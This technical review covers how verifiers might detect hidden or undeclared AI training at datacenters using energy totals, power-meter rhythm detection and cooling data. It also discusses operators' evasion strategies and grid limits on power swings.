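| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared FP16 operation (r₁ to r₂) | 1.10–2.19 pJ |
| Lowest energy per hidden INT8 operation (q) | 0.51 pJ |
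| Width of the overhead range | 41.2 W |
| Published FP16 peak | 312 trillion operations per second |
| Published INT8 peak | 624 trillion operations per second |
| Ratio of the two peaks (γ) | 2 |

These inputs give:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14
- b = 41.2 W/(0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26
- h\* = (2 − 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42
- β\* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The same calculation can be done in watts. At 42% utilization, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations per second, which take 144 watts at the lowest energy per operation and 287 at the highest. The difference between these, plus the overhead range, leaves 184 watts that the verifier can't account for. That is enough for about 361 trillion hidden INT8 operations per second, which is 1.16 times the chip's FP16 peak and as many as the chip could fit into the 58% of its time that is free.

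| Declared utilization (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case of 1.16 is deliberately generous to the operator. It combines the most favorable values for the declared work's energy use, the hidden work's energy use and the overhead, a combination that may not be achievable in any real schedule. The capacity limit also assumes published peak rates. Kimpson and colleagues' own programs reached only 247 trillion FP16 and 308 trillion INT8 operations per second, and at those rates the worst case falls to 0.91.

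The published peaks are still the safer choice for a verifier, since an operator's software may be faster than the verifier's and speed can depend on the data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports one test on a B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, in which the same set of matrix multiplications took 31.1 milliseconds with random weights and 18.9 with all-zero weights. The test did not establish why, but one plausible explanation is that data that takes less energy to process keeps a chip below its power limit, so it does not have to slow down.

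Other simplifications favor the verifier. Kimpson and colleagues could not vary the voltage, and a wider range of voltages would give the operator more room to conceal computation. They also used the chip's built-in energy counter, whereas a meter on the power cable would have its own calibration error and would also pick up conversion losses and cooling.

### Two runs with the same energy

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much of this room an operator could use in practice by comparing pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs performed the same number of declared FP16 operations. The honest run used data that takes more energy to process, then sat idle. The cheating run used data that takes less energy to process and put the energy saved toward hidden INT8 work. It passed if its energy stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations.

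| Declared utilization | Hidden work that passed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.216 | 0.41 |

At 10% utilization, the cheating runs did more work than the honest runs but used slightly less energy, averaging 1,279 joules compared with 1,291. At 21.6%, the formula allows hidden work of up to 0.72 and the experiment achieved 0.41, so the true limit lies between the two. Above about 24%, these programs were too slow to finish the cheating run in ten seconds.

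The experiment shows that at least 41% of an A100's capacity can go unnoticed by a verifier who checks only total energy and the declared format, so the bound is not just an artifact of pessimistic assumptions. But the experiment used artificial data chosen for how much energy it takes to process, and the hidden operations did not train anything. An operator serving a real model to customers would have less freedom to choose numbers that take little energy to process.

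### Conditions that lower the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then added conditions that would narrow the verifier's uncertainty. Each row of the table keeps all the conditions above it.

| Added condition | Worst case (β\*) | Could a verifier meet it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter, and the declared work really ran in FP16 | 1.16 | The meter, yes; confirming the work takes separate methods |
| The verifier observes clock speed and memory use | Not calculated | No |
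| The verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 | Only useful if it can observe the clock |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the model layers tested | 0.071 | This is an assumption about the hidden job |
| Overhead is that of a chip with a program loaded | 0.059 | This is an assumption about the chip's state |

Re-running the declared work with its real data would show how much energy it uses. The range of 1.09 pJ would then shrink to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume this difference is 0.05 pJ per operation. Their measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, which supports the figure for chips of the same model, but they did not test different models or cooling systems. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, the worst case would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

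Even a perfect match would help little if the operator's chips might be running at a different voltage. The energy needed for the declared work would then be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, and β\* would remain near 1. The verifier therefore needs to know the clock speed to infer the voltage. In principle, the chips could report their clock speeds in a way the verifier can trust, the site could lock the clock speeds, or an antenna could pick up the clock from the chips' radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready for use, so no verifier can currently reach 0.34 or any of the lower figures, which all depend on it.

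The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from excluding useless work, such as multiplying zeros, which takes little energy but doesn't train a model. Kimpson and colleagues converted a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to INT8 and ran it on real text in two configurations. The more efficient configuration used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy allows about a fifth as many operations. They caution that other useful computations might use less energy.

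This condition would be useful even without re-running anything. Putting 2.53 pJ into the formula for q, with the published case's other inputs unchanged, lowers the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.40. That is still a large fraction of a chip, and at a lower voltage the hidden work could use less energy than the tests suggest.

The final step lowers the bound to 0.059 by excluding the overhead of a cold chip with nothing loaded, because a chip doing declared work can't be in that state. Uncertainty about overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound. A trusted direct measurement of the overhead would reduce the bound to 0.030.

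Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who can assume that the hidden work runs in FP16. They argue that covert training of a frontier model would very likely use a 16-bit format and that INT8 is not viable for this. Under the FP16 assumption, the energy per hidden operation rises to 0.76 pJ and the speed advantage disappears (γ = 1). The worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work. The assumption is weaker for covert jobs that generate training data, because generating the data is inference and the argument covers only training.

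### From one chip to a mixed site

A lot of computation can be hidden at a large site even when β is small. A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If 100,000 A100s could each hide 1.16 times their FP16 capacity, they would perform 10²⁶ hidden operations in 32 days. At 0.059 times, it would take about 630 days.

That calculation multiplies the result for one chip by 100,000, and nobody has shown that this is valid. Kimpson and colleagues offer no version of the bound for a site with many chips and call it an open question. Every chip has its own utilization and its own free time, and the operator decides how to spread the declared work among chips and number formats.

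In a simplified example, two A100s share one meter and together perform declared work equal to 84% of one chip's capacity. If the work is spread evenly and uses as much energy as it can, the pair draws 776 watts. If instead one chip does all the declared work with as little energy as possible, and the other does only hidden INT8 work at its peak rate, the pair draws about 726 watts. This is below 776 watts, so the verifier sees nothing suspicious, although the hidden work equals twice one chip's FP16 capacity. If each chip had its own meter and its own declaration, the formula would limit hidden work to 0.32 of a chip on the first and 0.26 on the second.

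Spreading work across more chips can also change how much energy it takes. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), training a weather model took 115.6 kilowatt-hours on four H100s and 145.3 on sixteen, with the same total batch size. A verifier who knew what the operator had trained, but not on how many chips, would have to accept either figure.

Utilization also varies over time, especially where chips serve users. Suppose a chip's declared utilization is 10% for half the day and 90% for the other half. If the operator declares its work separately for each half, β is 0.47 in the first and 0.20 in the second, an average of about 0.34. If the verifier knows only the total for the day, it must use the average utilization of 50%, and β is 1.0. Detailed schedules could therefore help a lot, if the verifier can check them.

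Sites with several types of chip add further uncertainty. The extra power for each additional percent of peak arithmetic rate differed by a factor of up to 3.7 between the GPUs that Enskat and Wiesner tested, so the verifier needs to know which chips did the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a loophole that exists even with a separate meter on every server. Suppose that, for the same energy, one server can perform either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, while a second can perform either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could perform 200 operations of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. The declaration would include the right kinds of work and match both meters, but leave out half the operations. The paper proposes rejecting declarations that assign work to chips so inefficiently.

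The ratio γ also depends on the chip. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 3,850 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, four times the FP16 rate. If all the other inputs stayed at their A100 values, a γ of 4 would raise the worst case from 1.16 to about 1.56. The B300 belongs to the same generation, but INT8 would be a poor choice for hidden work on it. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), its peak is only 150 trillion operations per second for INT8, against 2,250 trillion for FP16 and 4,500 trillion for an 8-bit floating-point format. A verifier would have to measure the energy cost of every usable format on every type of chip at the site.

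Shared overhead is a bigger problem when the other uncertainties are small. If the verifier's estimate of a site's cooling and conversion losses were uncertain by 40 watts per chip, a tenth of an A100's power rating, β\* would rise only from 1.16 to about 1.28 in the published case. With all the added conditions in place, it would almost double, from 0.059 to 0.11.

When several tenants share a cooling plant, the verifier also has to estimate how much of this overhead belongs to the tenant it is checking. It cannot get that figure from the proportional or Shapley rules, which only divide a bill.

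The calculation depends on knowing the number of declared operations, but some tenants may have no duty to declare anything. A bank that rents racks for its own databases, for example, would appear in the total only as energy use. Unless the verifier meters those racks separately, it can't estimate how much energy they use, and all the energy attributed to them could have gone to hidden work elsewhere on the site.

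## Can the rhythm of a training run be found at a shared power meter?

Second-to-second changes in power can distinguish training from serving even when both use the same total energy. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single meter for a whole site and searched its readings for the iteration cadence, the rate at which a synchronous training run repeats its compute and communication phases. Five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

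### Why training has a rhythm and serving does not

Each iteration of a synchronous run consists of a compute phase followed by an exchange between GPUs, and no GPU can start the next iteration until the exchange ends. A GPU can draw close to its maximum rated power while computing and close to its idle power while communicating, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia.

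The GPUs switch between these phases together, so their swings add up in full, whereas independent fluctuations would mostly cancel.

A power spectrum shows how much of this variation occurs at each frequency, in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A load that repeats once a second produces a narrow peak at 1 Hz, which engineers call a line. It also produces weaker lines at 2 Hz, 3 Hz and so on, because the power jumps between two levels instead of varying smoothly. In a large training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded on racks of H100s, most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

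Serving also proceeds in steps, one for each token, but requests join and leave the batch at each step, so the length and power of the steps keep changing. These changes and the irregular bursts of prefill spread the variation in power over a broad band of frequencies, without a lasting peak at any one frequency.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned the training cycle into a mathematical model to study whether data centers could set off oscillations in the electricity grid. In their model, the length of one iteration is

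T = 1/(f₀(1 + ξ))

Here f₀ is the run's cadence, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and ξ is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1 that changes at every iteration. The compute phase takes up 55 to 80% of each iteration, and power drops by about 30% on average during the communication phase. Fine-tuning follows a similar cycle at 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, with a drop of about 80%.

Kimpson and colleagues adopted this model and added their own model of serving, which Ko and Zhu had left out. The serving model spreads the variation from decoding between 0.1 and 4 Hz and adds bursts of prefill at random times. Across the frequencies they searched, the simulated serving varied more than the training did, but the training line stood out from its surroundings about ten times as strongly. They deliberately made serving noisy by treating it as a single service. At a real site with many independent copies of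 a model, more of the variation would cancel.

### Why the line moves

The random number ξ widens the line (about 0.06 Hz at a cadence of 1 Hz) without moving its center. Other disturbances last longer and do move the center. Every iteration waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip, busy processor or congested network link delays the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which such faults slowed training by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day can shift a run's speed by another 1 to 2%.

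At a mixed site, jobs may also slow one another. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines jobs that share a power limit or a cooling system. When their combined demand is high, the chips slow down, so each job's rhythm depends on how much power the others are drawing.

To represent these effects, Kimpson and colleagues let the cadence of the main run drift slowly around its central value, with a standard deviation that ranged from zero to 1.5 Hz. The upper end is extreme, since the cadences in Ko and Zhu's model span only 1 Hz.

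### Following a moving line

Kimpson and colleagues' detector, the Viterbi tracker, uses a technique that engineers developed to follow faint tones in sonar recordings and physicists have since used to search for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the previous one. It then calculates each frame's power spectrum between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, in 23 frequency bins 0.0625 Hz wide.

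It next compares each bin with the median bin of the same frame. If S is the power in a bin and S̃ is the median, the contrast of the bin is

L = ln(S/S̃)

A bin with the median power has a contrast of 0, and a bin with twenty times the median has a contrast of about 3. The comparison stays within one frame, so a general rise in the site's activity does not look like a line.

A path picks one bin in every frame. Its score is the sum of the contrasts along the way, minus a penalty of λ for each bin it moves up or down between frames. The tracker finds the path with the highest score and divides by the number of frames, N:

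V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here kⱼ is the path's bin in frame j, the maximum is over all possible paths, and λ is 1. An invented example with four frames and three bins shows how the penalty works.

| Bin | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | **2.5** |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 | 1.0 | **3.0** | 0.5 |
| 0.8750 Hz | **3.0** | **2.5** | 0.5 | 0 |

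The path in bold has contrasts of 3.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 2.5, which add up to 11. It moves up one bin twice, which lowers the total to 9, so V is 9/4 = 2.25. The best path that stays in one bin is the bottom row, which scores 6/4 = 1.5.

Suppose instead that the strongest bin jumps back and forth between 0.875 and 1 Hz, with a contrast of 1.5 each time and 0 everywhere else. A path that followed it would gain 6 and lose 6, for a score of 0, because each of the three jumps crosses two bins. The best path stays in one bin and scores 3/4 = 0.75. Random variation from serving behaves more like this second case. One simulated serving trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

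A five-minute recording has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, too many to check one by one. The tracker therefore uses dynamic programming, which keeps only the best path to each bin in each frame. In the table, the best path to 0.9375 Hz in frame 3 scores 7.5, and reaching that point by another path could not improve the score of any path that continues from there. With 23 bins and 36 frames, the tracker finds the best overall path with fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

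### Results on simulated sites

Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 five-minute recordings of a site dominated by a training run and 200 of a site dominated by serving. The dominant workload had 90% of peak power at each site, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs ran in the background at both. The test therefore represents an operator who declares a serving site but uses most of it for training, so the results do not apply directly to a covert training job with a small share of the site.

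They set the threshold so that no more than 2 of the 200 serving recordings raised an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1%. With so few recordings, the true rate for the simulated site could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 3.6%.

The tracker detected every run whose cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of runs at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. Fixed-frequency tests did much worse. One finds the tallest peak in a spectrum averaged over the whole recording. It detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz, because drift spreads the signal's power over many frequency bins. A second test, which requires the rhythm to stay perfectly regular for five minutes, never detected more than 3% of runs because even ordinary variation between iterations breaks that regularity.

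Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark test that uses the average spectra of both kinds of simulated site, which no verifier would have. It detected every run at every level of drift. The recordings therefore contain enough information to catch all of these runs, and the tracker's few misses are due to its own limitations.

### How fast the meter must be

The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average power over no more than half a second. If a run repeats once a second and the meter averages over one second, every reading covers one complete cycle, and the highs and lows cancel. In general, averaging over τ seconds multiplies a swing at frequency f by

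|sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|

At 1 Hz, this is 0.64 for a half-second average and zero for a one-second average. The simulated detection rates fell accordingly:

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 1.00 |
| 2 | None | Close to 1.00 |
| 1 | None | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 s | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1 s | 0.32 |

A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a rhythm at its true frequency. With fewer, the rhythm appears at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from October 2024 at a large cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas. A grid instrument that reported 30 times a second showed a swing of 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz. A faster recorder at the same place showed the swing was 50 MW at about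 23 Hz.

Two readings a second are enough for the tracker, even though half of the simulated cadences are above 1 Hz, because aliasing makes those cadences appear as lines at lower frequencies, still inside the range it searches. Many meter designs prevent aliasing by filtering out fast variation before taking readings, and such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

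Equipment between the chips and the meter can also make the rhythm harder to detect. In simulation, the detection rate fell to between 45 and 63% when this equipment suppressed at least 90% of the power swing in a band near 1 Hz.

Grid companies already own instruments that are fast enough to measure the rhythm of a training run. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the companies' ordinary control systems update only every one to five seconds, which is too slow. But phasor measurement units, which many transmission companies have installed to watch for oscillations, report 30, 60 or 120 times a second and work well between 0.1 and 2 Hz. A verifier would still have to make sure that nobody could tamper with the instrument or its data.

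### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter, and who changes the training run to avoid an alarm. They tested eight classes of strategy in 46 settings. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. The fixed-frequency tests were much easier to defeat, and seven of the eight classes hid a large share of runs from them.

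Only one class of strategy seriously weakened the tracker. With it, the model needed more data to learn the same amount, although the chips ran no slower. To measure this effect, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, with and without the strategy, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error.

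| Form of the strategy | Five-minute recordings that escaped detection | Extra computation for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 267% |
| Second | 73% | 93% |

An operator would prefer the second form because it hides more and adds less overhead, so 93% is the more relevant figure. Choosing the best training settings separately for the honest and the disguised run lowered that figure only to 81%. On the same chips, a disguised run would take nearly twice as long, giving the verifier nearly twice as many readings.

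The overhead might be different for a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger. An operator might also find an untested strategy. Verifiers can also improve their methods. When Kimpson and colleagues combined evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one, detection of the second form rose from 28% to 36%.

None of the eight classes included batteries or software that flattens the whole power curve. Operators already have reasons to install these. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of one very large cluster.

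### How evidence builds up over a day

A frontier training run lasts for weeks or months, so a verifier can combine many five-minute recordings. Simply waiting for the first alarm would not work, because false alarms would come every day. Kimpson and colleagues instead give each recording a weight that depends on how unusual its score is. They compare it with the scores of 5,000 simulated serving recordings and calculate

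p = (1 + number of serving scores at least as high)/5,001

e = 1/(2√p)

The verifier multiplies the values of e together as the recordings come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

| Serving scores at least as high | p | e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 35 |
| 49 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 1,250 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two consecutive recordings that each score above all 5,000 serving scores would multiply the product by about 1,250, enough to raise an alarm even if the product was at its starting value. Less unusual recordings can have the same effect if there are enough of them.

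At a site that only serves models, e averages 1. The chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is then no more than 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee assumes the recordings are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%.

Kimpson and colleagues applied the test to 200 simulated day-long runs for each form of the strategy that had weakened the tracker. It caught every run that used the first form within six hours. With the second form, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long this test continued, because their scores were too similar to those of ordinary serving.

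If the real false-alarm rate were also about 0.1% per site per day, a verifier watching all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would get about one false alarm every ten days, instead of about 285 a day. But false alarms at a real site might not be independent, because a permitted job with a rhythm like training could produce high scores for weeks.

The simulated runs also started at the same moment as the test. In practice, a verifier would not know when a run would begin. A typical serving recording multiplies the product by about 0.8, so after a day without training the product would be far below a billionth, and a new run would need many high scores just to bring it back to 1. The verifier could restart the test every day, but each restart would add another 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm.

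### Loads that imitate training

The tracker detects a steady rhythm, whatever causes it. To see whether a more elaborate detector could do better, Kimpson and colleagues tested three methods: a simple sum of eight measurements of each recording, a statistical model that combined the same measurements, and a machine-learning classifier trained on the shape of the power curve. All three separated simulated training from simulated serving perfectly. But when tested on five loads that were not completing any training, every method classified at least 97% of each load's recordings as training.

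Three of the five could occur at a site with an honest operator: a program unrelated to AI that repeats a cycle of heavy and light calculation, a service whose requests arrive in regular waves, and a power controller that keeps overshooting its target and correcting itself. The other two did most or all of the calculations of training without producing a trained model.

If two loads draw power in the same pattern, any method that uses only power readings will flag them equally often, so more sensitive equipment would not solve this problem. An alarm therefore gives the verifier a reason to investigate but does not prove that the operator has trained a model.

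Batch inference is a likely source of such alarms at a mixed site because, like training, it repeats similar calculations and data transfers. A group of servers that handles only prefill may do the same. Kimpson and colleagues raise this possibility but did not simulate either case, so nobody knows how often these workloads would trigger the tracker.

A more familiar problem is that power controllers can add a rhythm of their own. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management and appeared whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on 10,000 cards would act independently. Their combined swing would be only about 100 times that of one card, while a synchronized training run would produce 10,000 times the training swing of one card.

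Faulty equipment can also create a rhythm. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes an oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that lasted about two hours on the network of Dominion Energy, a US utility. The owner of a data center confirmed that its uninterruptible power supplies caused it. The oscillation was far faster than any training cadence, but an unfiltered meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would record a 14.7 Hz swing as 0.7 Hz. This is a good reason to buy a faster meter than the minimum.

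A verifier could keep a list of each site's known lines and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own instruments. Making the list would require access to the site's equipment, and an operator who knew its contents might be able to exploit it. The list also wouldn't resolve alarms from permitted fine-tuning or small training runs, which produce a real training rhythm but break no rule.

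### What readings from a real site show

No one has yet tested the simulated recordings or the tracker on measurements from a facility with many GPUs. Ko and Zhu could not compare their training model directly with the power draw of a large site, because companies keep those records private. They found that its output resembled a published trace from Google and measurements of individual racks, and researchers at Meta and Amazon's cloud business said it matched their own experience. The nine-to-one split between the main run and the small jobs is an educated guess, based partly on conversations with data center developers.

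The serving model has even less support, since Kimpson and colleagues did not check it against any measured trace, yet the alarm threshold depends on it. They suggest that a verifier could set the threshold from a site's own readings during a period without training. The verifier would probably learn of such a period from the operator, so it would need another way to confirm that no training was running.

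Tests on one chip cannot fill this gap, because a single GPU has no others to wait for. The power of a single A100 varied by only about 0.4% with each iteration. Research on data center power also lacks measurements more generally. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centers and similar loads behave on the grid. They sorted the evidence by type of model and by the behavior the model was meant to reproduce. In 25 of the 33 combinations with any evidence, none of the evidence came from electrical measurements.

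The most informative readings come from a 100 MW data center on Dominion's network. In July 2025, after a nearby line went out of service, the utility's engineers noticed swings of 10 to 15 MW on the remaining line and suspected the grid was unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to the data center. Its power had already been rising and falling at 0.40 Hz before the outage, which only shifted more of that variation onto the remaining line. A later paper from the same group, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, identifies the site as an AI training load.

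These readings support the basic idea, since a training site's rhythm was visible from outside on a shared grid. They also show how far a real cadence can move. When Mishra and colleagues examined about a year of data, they found three main rhythms, each lasting for days or longer:

- **0.7 Hz** from mid-June to early September 2024, and never again.
- **0.4 Hz** in the summer of 2025, nearly a year after the site opened.
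- **0.2 Hz** at several other times, more often than either of the others.

In December 2024, the 0.2 Hz rhythm drifted continuously, while in 2025 it stayed steady. The 2024 drift is some evidence for the slow drift that Kimpson and colleagues added to their model. But their tracker searches only from 0.3 Hz upward, which excludes the 0.2 Hz rhythm. It might still detect the run from the weaker lines at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, though nobody has tested this. A verifier could also extend the search to lower frequencies, but would need frames longer than 16 seconds, which contain only about three cycles at 0.2 Hz.

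Choukse and colleagues likewise report that the period of the swings can range from a second or less to a few tens of seconds, depending on job size. If the largest runs swing most slowly, a tracker that searches only around 1 Hz would be least suited to those runs, which matter most.

The depth of the swings is also uncertain. Ko and Zhu assume a drop of 30% in their model. The swings of 10 to 15 MW at the Dominion site were at most 15% of its rated capacity, although the site may not have been running at full power. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth these swings, puts the drop at 80 to 95% of the load for large clusters of modern chips, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes power falling almost to idle. The deeper the real swings are relative to the simulated ones, the easier a run would be to find.

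The Dominion data cannot provide a detection rate because the utility did not know which jobs were running when. Measuring one would take readings from an external meter, the operator's true job records for the same period, and long stretches when the site was only serving models. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many GPUs with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment.

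## What do cooling, batteries and power smoothing do to the signal?

Power supplies, batteries and transformers lie between the chips and the grid, and liquid-filled pipes lie between the chips and the chiller plant. Each acts as a filter that passes some changes in power and weakens others, so a training rhythm may not reach the meter. Cooling is a low-pass filter, which means it passes slow changes and blocks most fast ones, because liquid, metal and air take time to warm up. Many operators also flatten their power draw on purpose to protect the grid, so a site that isn't trying to hide its training may still show no rhythm at its grid connection.

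### What is left after the cooling loop

A filter's time constant, τ, measures how slowly it responds. If a new job suddenly adds 1 MW of load, the heat reaching the chiller plant rises by 63% of that amount after one time constant and by 95% after three. For a load that cycles at frequency f, a simple low-pass filter multiplies the size of the swing by

1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

With a time constant of 300 seconds and a cycle of 1 Hz, 2πfτ is about 1,885, so a 10 MW swing in electrical power becomes a swing of about 5 kW in heat. If the coolant at a 100 MW site warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips, this swing changes its temperature by about 0.0005 °C. A verifier could in theory reverse the filter by multiplying the 1 Hz part of the readings by 1,885, but this would magnify the sensors' errors at that frequency by the same factor.

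| Length of one power cycle | Share of the swing left in the heat |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.05% |
| 5 seconds | 0.3% |
| 1 minute | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 30% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 1 day | Over 99.9% |

The loop changes hourly averages little because it only delays the heat. In the hour after the 1 MW job starts, the average rise in heat is 0.92 MW, since some of the energy goes into warming the loop. In each later hour, the average rise is almost exactly 1 MW.

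Real time constants vary with the cooling system and the position of the sensor. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) reports that heat from air-cooled servers takes a minute or longer to reach a temperature sensor elsewhere in the room. For a liquid loop that mixes well, the time constant is roughly the volume of liquid divided by the flow rate. Removing 1 MW with a temperature rise of 10 °C takes about 24 liters of water per second, so a loop holding 7,200 liters would have a time constant of five minutes.

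A sensor on one rack's branch would respond faster. If the branch of a 140 kW rack held 30 liters of coolant, its time constant would be about nine seconds, but even that would remove more than 98% of a 1 Hz swing. A verifier could measure a site's actual time constant by switching on a known load and timing the response.

Heat readings are therefore mainly a measure of energy. They are a useful check on the electricity meters because power turns into heat whichever line it arrives on. If the coolant carries away much more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the site probably has a supply that the verifier has not metered. A close match is weaker evidence that there is no such supply, because the coolant loop misses heat from air-cooled machines. A match also doesn't show how much computation the energy powered, and the hidden-compute bound limits that amount only loosely.

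Heat is only weak evidence of the kind of workload running. The daily cycle of a chat service would pass through the cooling loop almost unchanged, but a steady training run would look much like a long queue of batch inference.

### Metering tenants who share a cooling plant

Vercellino and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which one central plant of chillers, cooling towers, pumps and heat exchangers serves every room. The computers can account for up to 90% of a site's load, which leaves at least 10% for cooling, conversion losses and other overhead. The losses in a transformer or an uninterruptible power supply are the difference between meter readings on either side of it. A meter on a chiller measures the power it uses to cool all tenants, so dividing that power among them requires one of the cost-sharing rules.

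Colocation landlords already need to know something about each tenant's electricity use to enforce their contracts. According to Islam and Ren, a tenant may usually draw only about 80% of its subscribed power continuously and the full amount only occasionally, and the landlord may cut off a tenant that breaks this rule. To enforce it, the landlord must measure each tenant's total power, but may know little about individual racks. Rack meters can provide that total at large sites, where each tenant has at least one rack to itself, but at small sites several tenants may share a rack.

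The contracts can't replace power readings, because the subscribed amounts can add up to more than the hall can deliver. Operators oversell capacity because tenants rarely all peak together. Islam and Ren put the industry average at 120 kW of servers for every 100 kW of supply.

A coolant meter for one tenant would need a flow sensor and two thermometers on that tenant's branch. The heat removed is the flow multiplied by the temperature rise and the liquid's heat capacity. With a rise of 10 °C, thermometers that are each wrong by 0.1 °C in opposite directions would cause an error of 2%. For a tenant using 10 MW, that is 200 kW, which is more than a full rack at Atlanta draws.

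### Why operators flatten their power draw

The regular power swings of a large training run can damage the grid. Long transmission lines have natural frequencies below 1 Hz, and neighboring generators can oscillate against each other at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. Choukse and colleagues warn that training swings at these frequencies could set off growing oscillations. Faster swings, at about 7 Hz and above, can twist turbine shafts.

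Grid companies have begun to limit such swings. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), from California's grid operator and the state's main utilities, lists several US limits:

| Grid company or operator | Limit on fast changes in a site's power |
|---|---|
| Southern Company | Below 10 MW over 4–6 seconds |
| ERCOT, Texas (proposed) | Below 10 MW over 5 seconds |
| American Transmission Company and Southwest Power Pool | Below 25 MW over 5 seconds |
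| Long Island Power Authority | Below 10 MW at 0.1–5 Hz and below 3.5 MW at 5–55 Hz |

California has not yet chosen its own limit on cycling. Its proposed ramp limit of 20 MW per minute, averaged over ten minutes, would not affect the power swings from training, because a load that returns to its starting level every second barely changes the average.

*Integrating Large Loads* (Rashwan, 2026) describes similar rules elsewhere. Fingrid in Finland and TenneT in the Netherlands require sites that could cause slow oscillations to install either suitable controls or compensating equipment, such as batteries or storage in the racks. Alberta's grid operator requires designs that do not contribute to oscillations between 0.1 and 3 Hz, which covers the whole range that the cadence tracker searches. The body that writes North American reliability standards expects to file its first revisions for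 large computing loads by December 31, 2026, and more in 2027, according to the US federal energy regulator (FERC, 2026).

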